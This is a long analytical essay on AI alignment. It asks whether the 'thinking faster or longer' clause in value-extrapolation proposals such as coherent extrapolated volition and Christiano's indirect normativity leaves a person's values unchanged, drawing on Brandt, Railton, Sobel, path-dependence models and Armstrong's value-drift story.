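# Does thinking faster or longer leave a person's values unchanged? The assumption in proposals to extrapolate human values

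## What extrapolation proposals mean by thinking faster or longer

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. One part is the technical problem of making a system reliably pursue any chosen goal. Another is choosing the goal, which is hard to write down because people want many things, disagree with one another, and are often wrong about what would satisfy them.

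Some researchers would therefore tell an AI how to find its goal instead of specifying the goal directly. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this approach, indirect normativity, as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Extrapolation proposals take this approach by guiding an AI with what people would want after a hypothetical process of learning and thinking, called the idealization procedure. The procedure might give a person missing facts, remove their biases or give them far more time to think.

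Any such plan depends on how thinking affects the person who does it. Someone who reflects for another week will probably drop a few mistakes, but it is much less obvious that a further century of reflection would remove only mistakes and leave them caring about the same things.

### Why anyone would act on hypothetical wishes

The standard illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses and asks for box A. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B could give Fred box A as he asked, but then Fred wouldn't get the diamond. He would be disappointed and wish he had picked box B, and he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

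Fred wants a diamond both before and after the correction, so his request changes because he loses a false belief, while his values stay the same. This makes the case persuasive to almost everyone, but it also means the case proves less than it seems to, because very few questions about the future of humanity resemble a question about which box holds a diamond.

Yudkowsky recognizes this and gives a harder case, in which Fred would need much more than one new fact. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone asks what he would want the code of a well-behaved AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. He would also have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would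 recognize any of those future selves.

Extrapolation proposals depart so far from what people ask for partly because the alternatives look worse. Yudkowsky argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that a programmer who wrote ten moral principles into a powerful AI would lose whatever the ten left out. Moral opinion also changes. Racial segregation on American buses was within living memory when he wrote, and he expected that some practice now thought harmless would one day look as bad.

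Yudkowsky also offers a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda members, whose values the reader detests, are programming a powerful AI. They are competent and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He argues that telling them to give up their religion would be useless because they would not listen. The only useful advice would be general enough to lead people out of errors they cannot see in themselves. He suggests having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. He then takes the same advice, because he too may be making errors he cannot see.

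### The formula and its clauses

The resulting proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, "thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. It would act only where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point. The AI would first find out what arrangement people want next, and they might want to replace CEV with something else.

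He illustrates "thought faster" with a person who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With an extra week to think, the same person would see, and prefer, a simple method that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. As in the diamond case, the goal is fixed and the extra thinking improves the means.

He then extends "think faster", by what he admits is an arbitrary declaration, to cover thinking smarter, including "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes" that use more computing power or more neurons. He warns that the less the present person could understand the resulting wish, the greater its "distance". Distance is one of three measures, with "spread" and "muddle", that limit how far the AI may rely on an extrapolation. The phrase now covers both a week's thought about ropes and an enlarged brain, though these are very different things to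 do to a person.

Yudkowsky's formula covers changes of desire in the clause about being more the people we wished we were, which is separate from "thought faster." In his example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and believes he is protecting others, but a look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so if his hatred were reduced, he would be horrified at the plan.

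The last clause is about the company of other people. Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating the person someone would become by making decisions alone "in a padded cell". People predictably deal with other people, so an AI that left this out would predict wrongly. It would also omit the social forces that help to make people nicer.

When asked how the extrapolation would work, he described an ideal that the AI would only approximate: put new knowledge into a person's mind, have the person sit down and think for a year, and see what the person's opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. The year would be spent mostly thinking, but fifty years of growing up is most of an adult life, with friendships, losses and changes of occupation, and people usually expect living through all that to change them.

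A later restatement, *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, does not mention speed. It has a person ask what he or she would conclude with time to consider more arguments, so long as the arguments were not "hacking my brain". This proviso implies that an argument can change a person's mind without correcting it, but does not specify how to identify such arguments.

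### Christiano's modelled human

Yudkowsky called his own formula poetic. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano tried to specify such a procedure exactly enough to serve as a definition. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But to his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences.

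A critical essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), describes a construction that starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain and a specified environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. Whatever utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) the brain arrives at becomes the AI's goal. The essay compares this to defining a number as "how many primes lie below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is exact but which nobody can calculate.

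The AI need not carry it out either. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the utility of a possible world *w* as

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealized process of reflection,

and the AI is to choose the action with the highest expected U. An AI can have well-founded guesses about U long before it knows U. The deliberating human would almost certainly condemn torture, for example, so an AI that can reason about people as well as people do would have grounds to avoid torture from the start. The centuries of thought may never take place anywhere. They fix what the AI is trying to estimate.

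In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter considered what those centuries would be like for the person. The commenter pictured someone being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend a lifetime on a single moral question. The commenter thought such a person might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulated copy would feel exactly the same way. Christiano replied that the picture was not quite right. His deliberator would have unlimited computing power, and would probably begin by creating a very pleasant place to work and a community of emulations (working computer copies of particular people's brains) to work with.

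Christiano then conceded, though the commenter had not asked, that values might change in other ways. A person who finds apparently infinitely powerful computers at hand will realize that the whole situation is hypothetical, and Christiano expected that in that position his own view of how much hypothetical people matter morally would change. This change is hard to classify. The person has learned a fact, as Fred does when he learns where the diamond is, but the person's moral view has also changed because of a circumstance that the procedure itself created.

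*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a related complaint, that seemingly technical choices about the model are ethical choices. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the modelled brain. But the capacity to go hungry is part of what grounds sympathy with people who suffer, which is a reason to include it. Someone must also choose a stopping rule, which determines when the simulated reflection ends and its result is used, and the author doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about it. The complaint seems right, but it shows only that these choices could matter and gives little indication of how much.

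### Speed, time and ability

"Thinking faster or longer" can mean three different changes. A pure speed-up runs the same sequence of mental states in less outside time. More subjective time, measured in the thinker's own mental steps, lets the sequence continue past the point it would otherwise have reached. Greater ability changes the thinker, so that the same starting point leads to different steps.

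Pure speed-up is the easiest to analyse, and the result is a little deflating. Take a closed mind, one that receives nothing from outside. Let its successive states be s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and let a fixed rule F lead from each to the next:

sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ).

If a step takes τ seconds at normal speed, the mind reaches state sₙ after nτ seconds. At *k* times normal speed, it reaches the same state after nτ/*k* seconds, because F does not depend on *k*. The person's ten-thousandth thought is therefore the same at either speed, as are their values and mistakes at that point, though they get there sooner at the faster speed. If the steps involve chance, the probabilities are the same at either speed.

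If the mind receives input from the world, each step depends on both the present state and the input at that moment, so the rule becomes sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ, x(tₙ)), where x(tₙ) is the input at outside time tₙ = nτ/*k*. Speed then makes a difference, because changing *k* changes which input arrives at each step. A pure speed-up can change values only in this way.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and sees the outside world, through a camera, as if slowed by a factor of a thousand. Tomasik (2011) quotes the passage in *Sentience and clock speed*. At that speed, the conversions are as follows.

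| Outside time | Subjective time at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 36.5 days | 100 years |

A century of thought therefore fits into little more than a month. But an outsider who takes one minute to answer a question keeps the fast thinker waiting for about 17 hours, and ten such answers in a row take up a subjective week. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) describes a mind at 10,000 times normal speed writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times normal speed doing a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The second figure is about right, since 1,000 years divided by a million is a little under nine hours. The paper also says the 10,000-fold mind would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, but a cup takes about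 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, so the wait would be closer to an hour and a quarter.

An emulation at these speeds cannot hold an ordinary conversation with people outside. It must either think mostly alone, with whatever effects isolation has on a mind, or have companions who run as fast as it does, as in Christiano's community of emulations.

Speed also matters if the process stops after a fixed amount of outside time. A mind running at a thousand times normal speed will have gone through a thousand times as many steps by then, so it gets more subjective time. A purely hypothetical procedure usually has no such deadline. Christiano's definition would pick out the same utility function whether the modelled brain ran fast or slowly, so long as nothing from outside reached it and its own steps determined when it stopped.

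Despite its label, Yudkowsky's banana example is a case of more subjective time, because he gives the person an extra week. More time yields later states of the same mind, and the mathematics above does not guarantee that the values in a later state match those in an earlier one. Greater ability replaces the rule F with another rule, so the new sequence can differ from the old one from the first step. A mind with more working memory might notice a contradiction that the original never would, and it might come to care about things that the original could not hold in mind.

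### The neutrality claim

The neutrality claim is that faster or longer thinking changes what a person values only by removing error. Wishes can still change, as Fred's request does from A to B. But if the claim is true, whenever a person wants something after the extra thinking that he or she did not want before, the difference comes from correcting a mistake of fact, reasoning or method, as judged by standards the person already held.

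Extrapolation proposals assume that more thinking removes a person's errors and leaves their values unchanged. Merely speeding up a mind that receives no new input changes neither its values nor its errors, so the assumption is trivially true about values and false about errors. The dispute is about giving a person more subjective time to think. The assumption is bolder still when the person also becomes more able, because the thinker then changes along with the amount of thinking.

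Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano says outright that thinking faster or longer leaves values unchanged. Yudkowsky comes closest when he explains why people's extrapolated wishes might agree. He says some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts and would shrink if people knew more. Others rest on "poor solutions to cognitive problems", and for these his remedy is thinking faster. He lists separately the impulses that would count for less in the people we wished we were, which suggests that thinking faster corrects people's solutions while something else improves the people themselves. But in the same document he expects humanity's morals to grow and describes his subjects as growing up for fifty years, so it would be unfair to attribute the claim to CEV as a whole. Christiano's remark about hypothetical people shows that he did not expect values to stay the same.

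Still, the proposals depend on something close to this assumption. Giving Fred box B counts as helping him because he wanted the diamond from the beginning. If a century of thought gave him new desires without correcting any mistake, the diamond example would not show that an AI serving those desires was helping Fred.

There are roughly four views on whether thinking faster or longer leaves a person's values unchanged. Some people think it does, or nearly does, because a mind that reasons well will use the extra time to serve its original values better. Others think that long thinking changes the values themselves, so the thinker who reports back may no longer speak for the person who began. Defenders of moral growth agree that values change, but argue that some of the changes are improvements the earlier person would have reason to welcome. Others hold that the amount of thinking matters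 less than its conditions, because the thinker's company, surroundings, the order in which they encounter arguments, and the rule for when to stop determine what they conclude.

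## The view that more thinking only removes error

People who hold that longer thinking leaves values unchanged usually start with examples of mistaken beliefs about means. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, a man who wants gin is about to drink petrol because he believes it is gin. If someone tells him the truth, he won't drink it, but he will still like gin. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that the man's only fault is a false belief about the means to a given end. Fred's diamond is the same kind of case.

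Much thinking is a search for better means to an end. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) treats machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in many different environments. If a machine's goal were to make paperclips, its skill at making them would be no reason to expect it ever to decide it had made enough, or to yield to a moral argument. If human thinking works the same way, a century of it would make people far better at getting what they want without changing what they want.

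Some human desires that look basic disappear when the person learns more. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that the two of them are incompatible. She may want the marriage for its own sake (an intrinsic desire), so her mistake is not that she chose a poor means to some further goal. Donald Hubin's approach, as Sobel describes it, treats her values as fixed even here. If she married him and was disappointed, that would be a sign that she had never intrinsically desired the marriage and had been mistaken about her own desires.

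This view is the purest form of the neutrality claim, and it fits how people talk when they say they never really wanted something. It is also suspiciously hard to refute, because whenever someone drops a want after long thought, a defender of the view can say that the want was never there. The claim therefore needs evidence of what the person wanted before, other than the later change of mind.

Yudkowsky similarly extends the diamond case to Fred's wish to kill Steve. If Fred were free of his hatred, he would regret having had that wish. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would treat this regret much like Fred's regret at having picked the empty box.

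### Brandt's test and Railton's adviser

Philosophers worked on similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. Muehlhauser and Helm group CEV with theories in which a person's good depends on what they would want if fully informed. The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed the versions most relevant here.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt tests whether a desire is rational by a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy, which is not the treatment of that name. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt excludes the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in values from outside. A desire is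 rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. If a desire fades, only facts and logic have acted on it, so it is natural to conclude that it depended on ignorance.

The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but who isn't worried because sixty is so far off. If dwelling on the facts could extinguish her desire to start smoking, that would benefit her future self.

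Brandt also had an account of how desires go wrong. People come to want a type of event partly because it has gone along with pleasant events in the past, and this kind of learning can misfire. In an abstract in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), he lists seven defects that reflection can expose:

- an inadequate representation of the facts
- the influence of a temporary motivational state
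- generalization from abnormal cases
- overlooking unpleasant facts about the object
- failure to distinguish things that differ
- suggestions by teachers
- false or unjustified beliefs

Most of these look like faults in learning. Someone who has avoided all dogs since one bit him at age four has generalized from an unusual case, and he can find this out without changing his mind about anything more fundamental.

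In the passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Railton instead defines a person's good as what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of thought or of instrumental rationality. The informed person acts as an adviser, and only what he wants for his actual self matters. An adviser who already speaks every language has no use for French lessons, but he may want his actual self to take them. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" views. Railton improves the adviser only by adding information and removing error, and does not require him to become kinder or to care about different things.

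### Harmless desires that would not survive

Brandt's test awkwardly implies that a desire can be irrational even when it doesn't rest on a mistake. Suppose a woman who loves swimming in the sea has to picture, repeatedly and in great detail, everything that lives, dies and excretes in the water. She may never enjoy a swim again. Her desire to swim would then fail the test, even though each fact is true and she was not mistaken about what swimming is like.

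Loeb (1995) connects this kind of problem with how a person receives the information. Informed desires seem better than uninformed ones because the person knows more, but Brandt's theory concerns only the information's effects. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related charge that Brandt conflates conditioning with rational deliberation. On that reading, his test usefully distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but this is not the distinction between rational and irrational desires.

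The test also passes desires that it should reject. Sennett points out that some people learn a desire so firmly in childhood that no amount of information changes it. A compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire by Brandt's definition, and so does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Brandt noticed that firmly learned desires would pass the test and accepted this result.

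The best reply gives up the idea that whatever survives exposure is rational. David Enoch charges that those who think desires determine a person's good have no good rationale for idealizing those desires. Sobel answers that the information is meant to give an accurate idea of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers would cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case toothpaste spoiled the first taste. A desire formed in these conditions is more genuinely a desire for its object. By this standard, the swimmer's disgust is like the toothpaste, because it spoils the swim and she learns nothing new from it about what swimming was like for her.

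Railton's view offers another defence. A fully informed adviser might shudder whenever she enters the sea and still want her ordinary self to go on enjoying it.

These replies handle the swimmer example, but they make the neutrality claim harder to apply, because someone now has to decide which facts tell a person about the option and which merely interfere with her response to it. This is fairly easy for ice cream but much harder for a religious vocation or the decision to have children, where a person may change her mind mostly because she comes to see the option differently.

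### Doubt about values as an unfinished calculation

Someone halfway through a long multiplication does not know the answer, although the numbers and the rules of arithmetic already determine it. Doubt about what follows from things already settled is called logical uncertainty. Some defenders of extrapolation think of doubt about one's values in the same way. In their view, people's habits of weighing arguments, noticing conflicts and deciding which feelings to trust amount to a procedure for working out what they value, and people have completed only a little of it.

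On this view, more thinking doesn't change a person's values, just as finishing a multiplication doesn't change the product. If she gets a different answer on the second attempt, she has corrected a mistake. Christiano's definition is similar, since his modelled human's conclusions are fixed before anyone knows them.

This view also explains why people reflect at all. They ask what they would think if they understood a situation better or were less angry, and the question seems to them to have an answer.

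Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people choose inconsistently perhaps because several valuation systems in the brain compete. These include a habit-like system that repeats whatever worked before and a "model-based" system that guides deliberate, goal-directed behaviour. They suggest that the model-based system might contain a "hidden" utility function that the person would endorse on reflection but does not consistently act on.

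They also cite evidence that people are poor judges of what they want. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few noticed the switch, and those who missed it readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. If people know this little about their preferences, longer thinking has plenty of error to remove. But the experiment fits equally well with the possibility that many preferences are too slight for there to be much to discover.

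### Thought as repeated measurement

A simple model shows what longer thinking would achieve if the neutrality claim were true. Suppose that the weight a person gives to strangers' interests has a fixed true value *v* on a scale from 0 to 100. She cannot observe *v* directly, but each period of thought, say a week, gives her a noisy reading of it:

rᵢ = v + eᵢ.

The errors eᵢ average out to zero, have a standard deviation (a typical size) of 10 points, and are independent of one another. The variance of the sum of *n* such errors is 10² × n, so the variance of their average is 10²/n. If she averages her *n* readings, the typical error is therefore

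10/√n.

After 4 periods it is 5 points, and after 100 it is 1.

The model fits some of the evidence about moral judgement. Muehlhauser and Helm cite findings that people judge differently when they smell fresh bread or feel clean. Hardly anyone wants their ethics to depend on such things. If the findings hold up, averaging should remove these influences, because they vary from one occasion to the next.

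The result holds only if *v* stays fixed, the readings share no bias, and the readings are independent. The table gives the typical error when all three conditions hold, when every reading is 3 points too high, and when any two readings have a correlation of 0.1, meaning they tend slightly to err in the same direction.

| Periods of thought | All three conditions hold | Shared bias of 3 points | Correlation of 0.1 |
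|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

If the readings share a bias *b*, the typical error is √(b² + 100/n), which never falls below *b*. If they have a correlation ρ, it is 10√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), so with ρ = 0.1 the average of a hundred readings is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones. In both cases the first few periods reduce the error a great deal, but the next ten thousand hardly change it. If *v* itself changes, the model needs another term for drift.

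There is reason to expect a person's errors to share a bias. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an algorithm by Nielsen and Jensen that learns a person's utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random deviations from a "true" function. They think neuroscience better supports the view that the deviations come from the brain's other valuation systems. More thinking will not average out a habit that pulls a person the same way every week, so she would have to identify it and correct for it.

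Independence is even harder for a single mind. Each state of a mind develops from the one before, so someone starting her fortieth week of reflection remembers what she concluded in the thirty-ninth and probably feels some loyalty to it. Earlier experiences also shape later ones. Sobel recalls his earlier argument that nobody could accurately compare all of their possible first kisses, because after several they could no longer experience another as a first kiss.

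Emulating the person would partly solve this problem. The operators could reset the emulation to the same starting state before each period of thinking, or run many copies and give them the arguments in different orders. The readings would then be more independent, but every copy would still start with the original person's biases.

### Eight people who seem to be mistaken

The model also assumes that there is a *v* to measure. One philosopher who is drawn to idealized values but troubled by the theory gives eight cases in which a person's present attitudes seem mistaken. The last column below covers what would determine the corrected attitude.

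| Present attitude | What would change it | What determines the result |
|---|---|---|
| A man wants his puppy to be happy, but it is an unconscious robot | Learning what it is | The fact |
| A woman is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend | Learning where the passion comes from | Her rejection of that motive |
| A woman thinks the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being | Learning more of the view's counterintuitive implications, and switching to total well-being | How she weighs intuition against theory |
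| A man would rather spend $10,000 on a piano than donate it, though he knows the money would save several lives | Imagining those lives more vividly | What he imagines, and how vividly |
| A man trapped by a boulder cannot bring himself to cut off his hand, though he will die otherwise | Reflecting calmly | His wish to live |
| A woman prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Noticing that she loses money by trading in a circle | Which preference she drops |
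| A man thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save his suit, permissible to buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and thinks the two cases morally alike | Noticing the inconsistency | Which belief he drops |
| A woman wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she did not | Losing the desire | Her wish about her own desires |

The philosopher considers only the robot puppy case a straightforward mistake about means. That seems right, but the neutrality claim also allows corrections by other standards the person already holds. For example, the man under the boulder wants to live, and the woman with the cause presumably disapproves of adopting causes to impress people.

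The woman who wants her colleague to suffer is a less certain case. Her wish to be rid of that desire is itself a desire, so a defender of the view has to explain why the wish should prevail over the malice. More thinking also might not remove the malice, since she could reflect for a century, condemning it throughout, and still feel it.

In the other four cases, the person's existing attitudes leave more than one answer open. Suppose the woman with the circular preferences pays $10 for each trade. After three trades she holds the ticket she started with and is $30 poorer, which is a good reason to drop one of her preferences. Which city then comes first depends on which preference she drops. It is New York if she drops Los Angeles over New York, San Francisco if she drops New York over San Francisco, and Los Angeles if she drops San Francisco over Los Angeles. She might settle on New York,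 but the inconsistency did not require it, and averaging more readings cannot find her true ranking if she does not yet have one.

The man with the suit would drop the belief that the two cases are alike and keep buying suits. Someone else with the same three beliefs might keep that belief and start giving his money away. The man with the piano already knows the relevant fact. Vividly imagining the people he could save might persuade him to donate, but imagining thirty years of evenings at the piano just as vividly might change his mind back.

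A defender of neutrality can fairly say that about half of the items on the list support their view. In the rest, the person makes a choice that their earlier attitudes did not determine.

### A goal in a slot

The neutrality claim holds fully for a mind whose goal is stored separately from the rest of its software. For example, a robot's programmers might write "maximize paperclips" in a utility function slot, a part of the software reserved for the robot's goal. They can then give the robot more knowledge, speed and intelligence without changing the slot, and check that the goal is still the same. Any change in the robot's plans must come from better information or better reasoning. But the programmers can already find out what this robot values by reading the slot, so they don't need an idealization procedure.

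Humans, as far as anyone knows, have no such slot. Their beliefs, desires, habits and ways of reasoning are mixed together, and the procedure is supposed to turn this mixture into something that can serve as the robot's written goal does. For many questions, its designers have no separate record of the person's values to check the result against, so they cannot simply require the procedure to leave those values unchanged. If they defined the person's values as whatever the procedure produces, the neutrality claim would be true by definition, but it would be equally true of a procedure that included brainwashing.

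The comparison to an unfinished calculation has the same problem. The product of two numbers is the same no matter who multiplies them or in what order. A person's habits of reflection might also lead to a single answer, or the answer might depend on which books the person read first.

The hidden utility function is the most promising defence of this view, because it would give humans something like a slot for values after all. Researchers could then check the results of reflection against what they found in the brain. But Muehlhauser and Helm offer it only as a possibility, and they also describe human values as dynamic and say the brain usually encodes value relative to a changing reference point. They don't expect extrapolation to leave every value unchanged, either. They hope it will make values simpler and more consistent, and they wonder whether someone who could choose his own preferences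 would still demand regular ice cream. Losing that desire would remove an error only if wanting ice cream had been a mistake by the person's own standards.

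## The view that long thinking changes the values themselves

A century of clear thought would be worth losing a taste for ice cream, but critics of the neutrality claim expect people to lose much more. They think long reflection causes value drift, meaning changes in what someone cares about that correct no mistake and that the earlier person would not endorse. A man who came back from the century might sincerely say that he was the same person with fewer confusions and still be wrong.

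Extra time does not push anyone's values in any direction by itself, so the critics have to explain what would.

### The order of the arguments

In 2008 Marcello, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essays about metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true), objected that extrapolation might not lead to one answer. A person who hears many moral arguments has to decide which to trust, and Marcello pointed out that "the mood you were in upon hearing them" could influence that decision. The arguments she trusts then affect how she judges the next ones, so a bad night's sleep early on might greatly change what she finally believes.

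A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a woman gives strangers' interests a weight of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and keeps meeting the same two arguments, one for a weight of 90 and the other for a weight of 20. She takes an argument seriously only if the weight it supports is no more than 40 points from her current one, and then she moves halfway towards it.

If she hears the argument for 90 first, it is just close enough to persuade her, and she moves to 70. The argument for 20 is now 50 points away, so she dismisses it. Each time she hears the argument for 90 again, she moves closer to 90. If she hears the argument for 20 first, she moves to 35, dismisses the argument for 90 from then on, and ends up near 20.

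Now suppose she hears the argument for 90 first, but rejects it because a bad mood that morning has narrowed her range to 35 points. The next day her range is back to normal, and she accepts the argument for 20 and again ends up near 20. By the end she has heard both arguments hundreds of times, so more time does not help her. When thinking is like repeated measurement, the effects of different moods cancel out over time, but here the mood has a permanent effect because it affects which later arguments she accepts.

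A defender of neutrality can answer that dismissing an argument because its conclusion seems far-fetched is a bias that a good procedure would remove. This is partly right, but someone who gave no weight to her existing convictions would have to accept any clever proof that she should torture people, unless she could find the flaw in it. She needs some limit, and 40 points is not obviously more correct than 60. With a limit of 60, she would never settle if the arguments alternated, but would swing between about 43 and 67 forever, depending on which she had heard last.

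The philosopher who gave the eight cases of apparent mistake describes how this happens in ordinary life. A man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is keen on cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending his time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might have ended up with very different opinions, and neither set of opinions would have to contain an error. Experiments have also found that the order in which people consider moral examples affects their verdicts, though these experiments covered minutes rather than decades.

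The comparison with an unfinished multiplication requires that people already have a fixed plan for working out their values, and the same philosopher doubts that they do. Suppose Bob has to design a council of advisers to settle what he values. His design might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast or which books he read first. If someone asks Bob which possible design best represents his real plan, his breakfast might affect that answer too.

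None of this proves that different orders lead to different final results. The philosopher allows that they may converge once obvious missteps are excluded. The LessWrong commenter orthonormal argues that divergence might not matter much. Orthonormal imagines a thousand emulations of Paul Christiano living together comfortably and immortally while they discuss what an AI should do with the universe. Once a large supermajority favours a workable plan, the AI carries it out. Orthonormal agrees that slightly different versions of the set-up might lead to very different plans, but would still consider a random draw from the honest versions a pretty good outcome.

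Orthonormal's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks path dependence makes extrapolation worthless, but it doesn't support the neutrality claim. If one honest run ends near 20 and another near 90, the two results can't both match what the woman cared about when she started at 50. The reply also depends on nearly all the honest versions turning out well, which is a separate question.

### Why nobody can sample every life

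Railton's fully informed adviser would have to know what each of a person's possible lives would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could know this and remain a fair judge of all the lives. Rosati made a related argument in 1995.

The adviser has to live the lives, or have experiences that match them, because much of what matters in a life cannot be learned from descriptions. A man who has been deaf from birth, for example, does not find out what it is like to be moved by a song by reading about it.

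Suppose the adviser lives the lives one after another. Sobel's example is an Amish person who does not know what other options her society offers her. Not knowing is part of what her life is like. Someone who arrives from a career in finance can do the same farm work and go to the same services, but he remembers the alternatives, so he is not having her experience. Each life also changes the adviser who goes on to live the next one. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders, and the adviser has no obvious reason to trust the judgment that results from one order over the judgment that results from another.

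Sobel also considers wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This solves the problem while each life lasts, but the adviser eventually has to compare the lives. He remembers how a life of prayer felt when he believed in it, and he also remembers finding prayer absurd. The believer and the unbeliever would have ranked the lives differently. The adviser who has both sets of memories has an outlook of his own, and it is hard to see why that outlook should be the accurate one.

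Rosati argues that what someone can appreciate in a life depends on her temperament, abilities and concerns. For example, a shy woman who spends a year as a politician learns what politics is like for a shy woman. To learn what it is like for someone who loves crowds, she would have to become such a person, and she would have to change again to appreciate life as a hermit. She cannot have all these temperaments at once. If she became a very different person, her original self could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should settle what is good for her.

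These arguments are powerful against the idea of an adviser with complete information about every life, but they don't rule out ordinary comparisons. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village can usually say something useful about which suited her, even though the first affected how she saw the second. With emulations, designers could give each life to a separate copy, so that nobody had to forget anything. The copies would probably disagree, though, and the result would depend partly on the rule someone chose for combining their opinions.

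*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives experience a much larger role in shaping values. In its example, a hunter-gatherer wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief. In other circumstances, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The essay concludes that a person doesn't "really" want anything apart from circumstances. One commenter replied that most of these goals are means to something else. In the commenter's view, the mathematician probably enjoys puzzles or wants status from publishing, so his basic priorities need not differ from the hunter's.

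The reply works for some goals, but only if we describe them very loosely. "Status" covers both being a chief and being a respected mathematician, but an AI that made the hunter a respected mathematician would not have given him what he wanted.

### A thinker who decides when to stop

In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines what reflection might do to him. The first version of him wants to be more altruistic. The second is perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third sees no good reason to rank humans above animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature. Sentience has no clear definition, so the fourth includes all living things. The boundary of life looks just as arbitrary because of viruses, so the fifth decides to value all worthwhile things, including art and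 beauty. The sixth finds beauty in everything and therefore values everything. The seventh is in turmoil because animals keep eating other animals and destroying valuable rocks, so he resolves to destroy all life and create an unchanging world for the objects that remain.

In Armstrong's example, each version of him becomes what the previous version wanted to be, but the first is appalled by the seventh. Armstrong doesn't think the seventh version's values should carry any weight just because they developed from his own. Torture could also start with his values and turn them into almost anything, and nobody would say he should defer to the result.

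The story is a rather weak example because several of its steps look like errors, which a defender of neutrality would expect better thinking to remove. For instance, a vague boundary around sentience is no reason to care as much about bacteria as about dogs. One commenter also noticed that "value all worthwhile things" is circular, and that the fifth Armstrong, supposedly cleverer than the first, should have spotted this. Armstrong replied that readers could substitute their own example of drift.

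Yudkowsky responded by imagining a human who shows the seven steps to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work. The AI asks which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another commenter's continuation of the scene, the human admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe.

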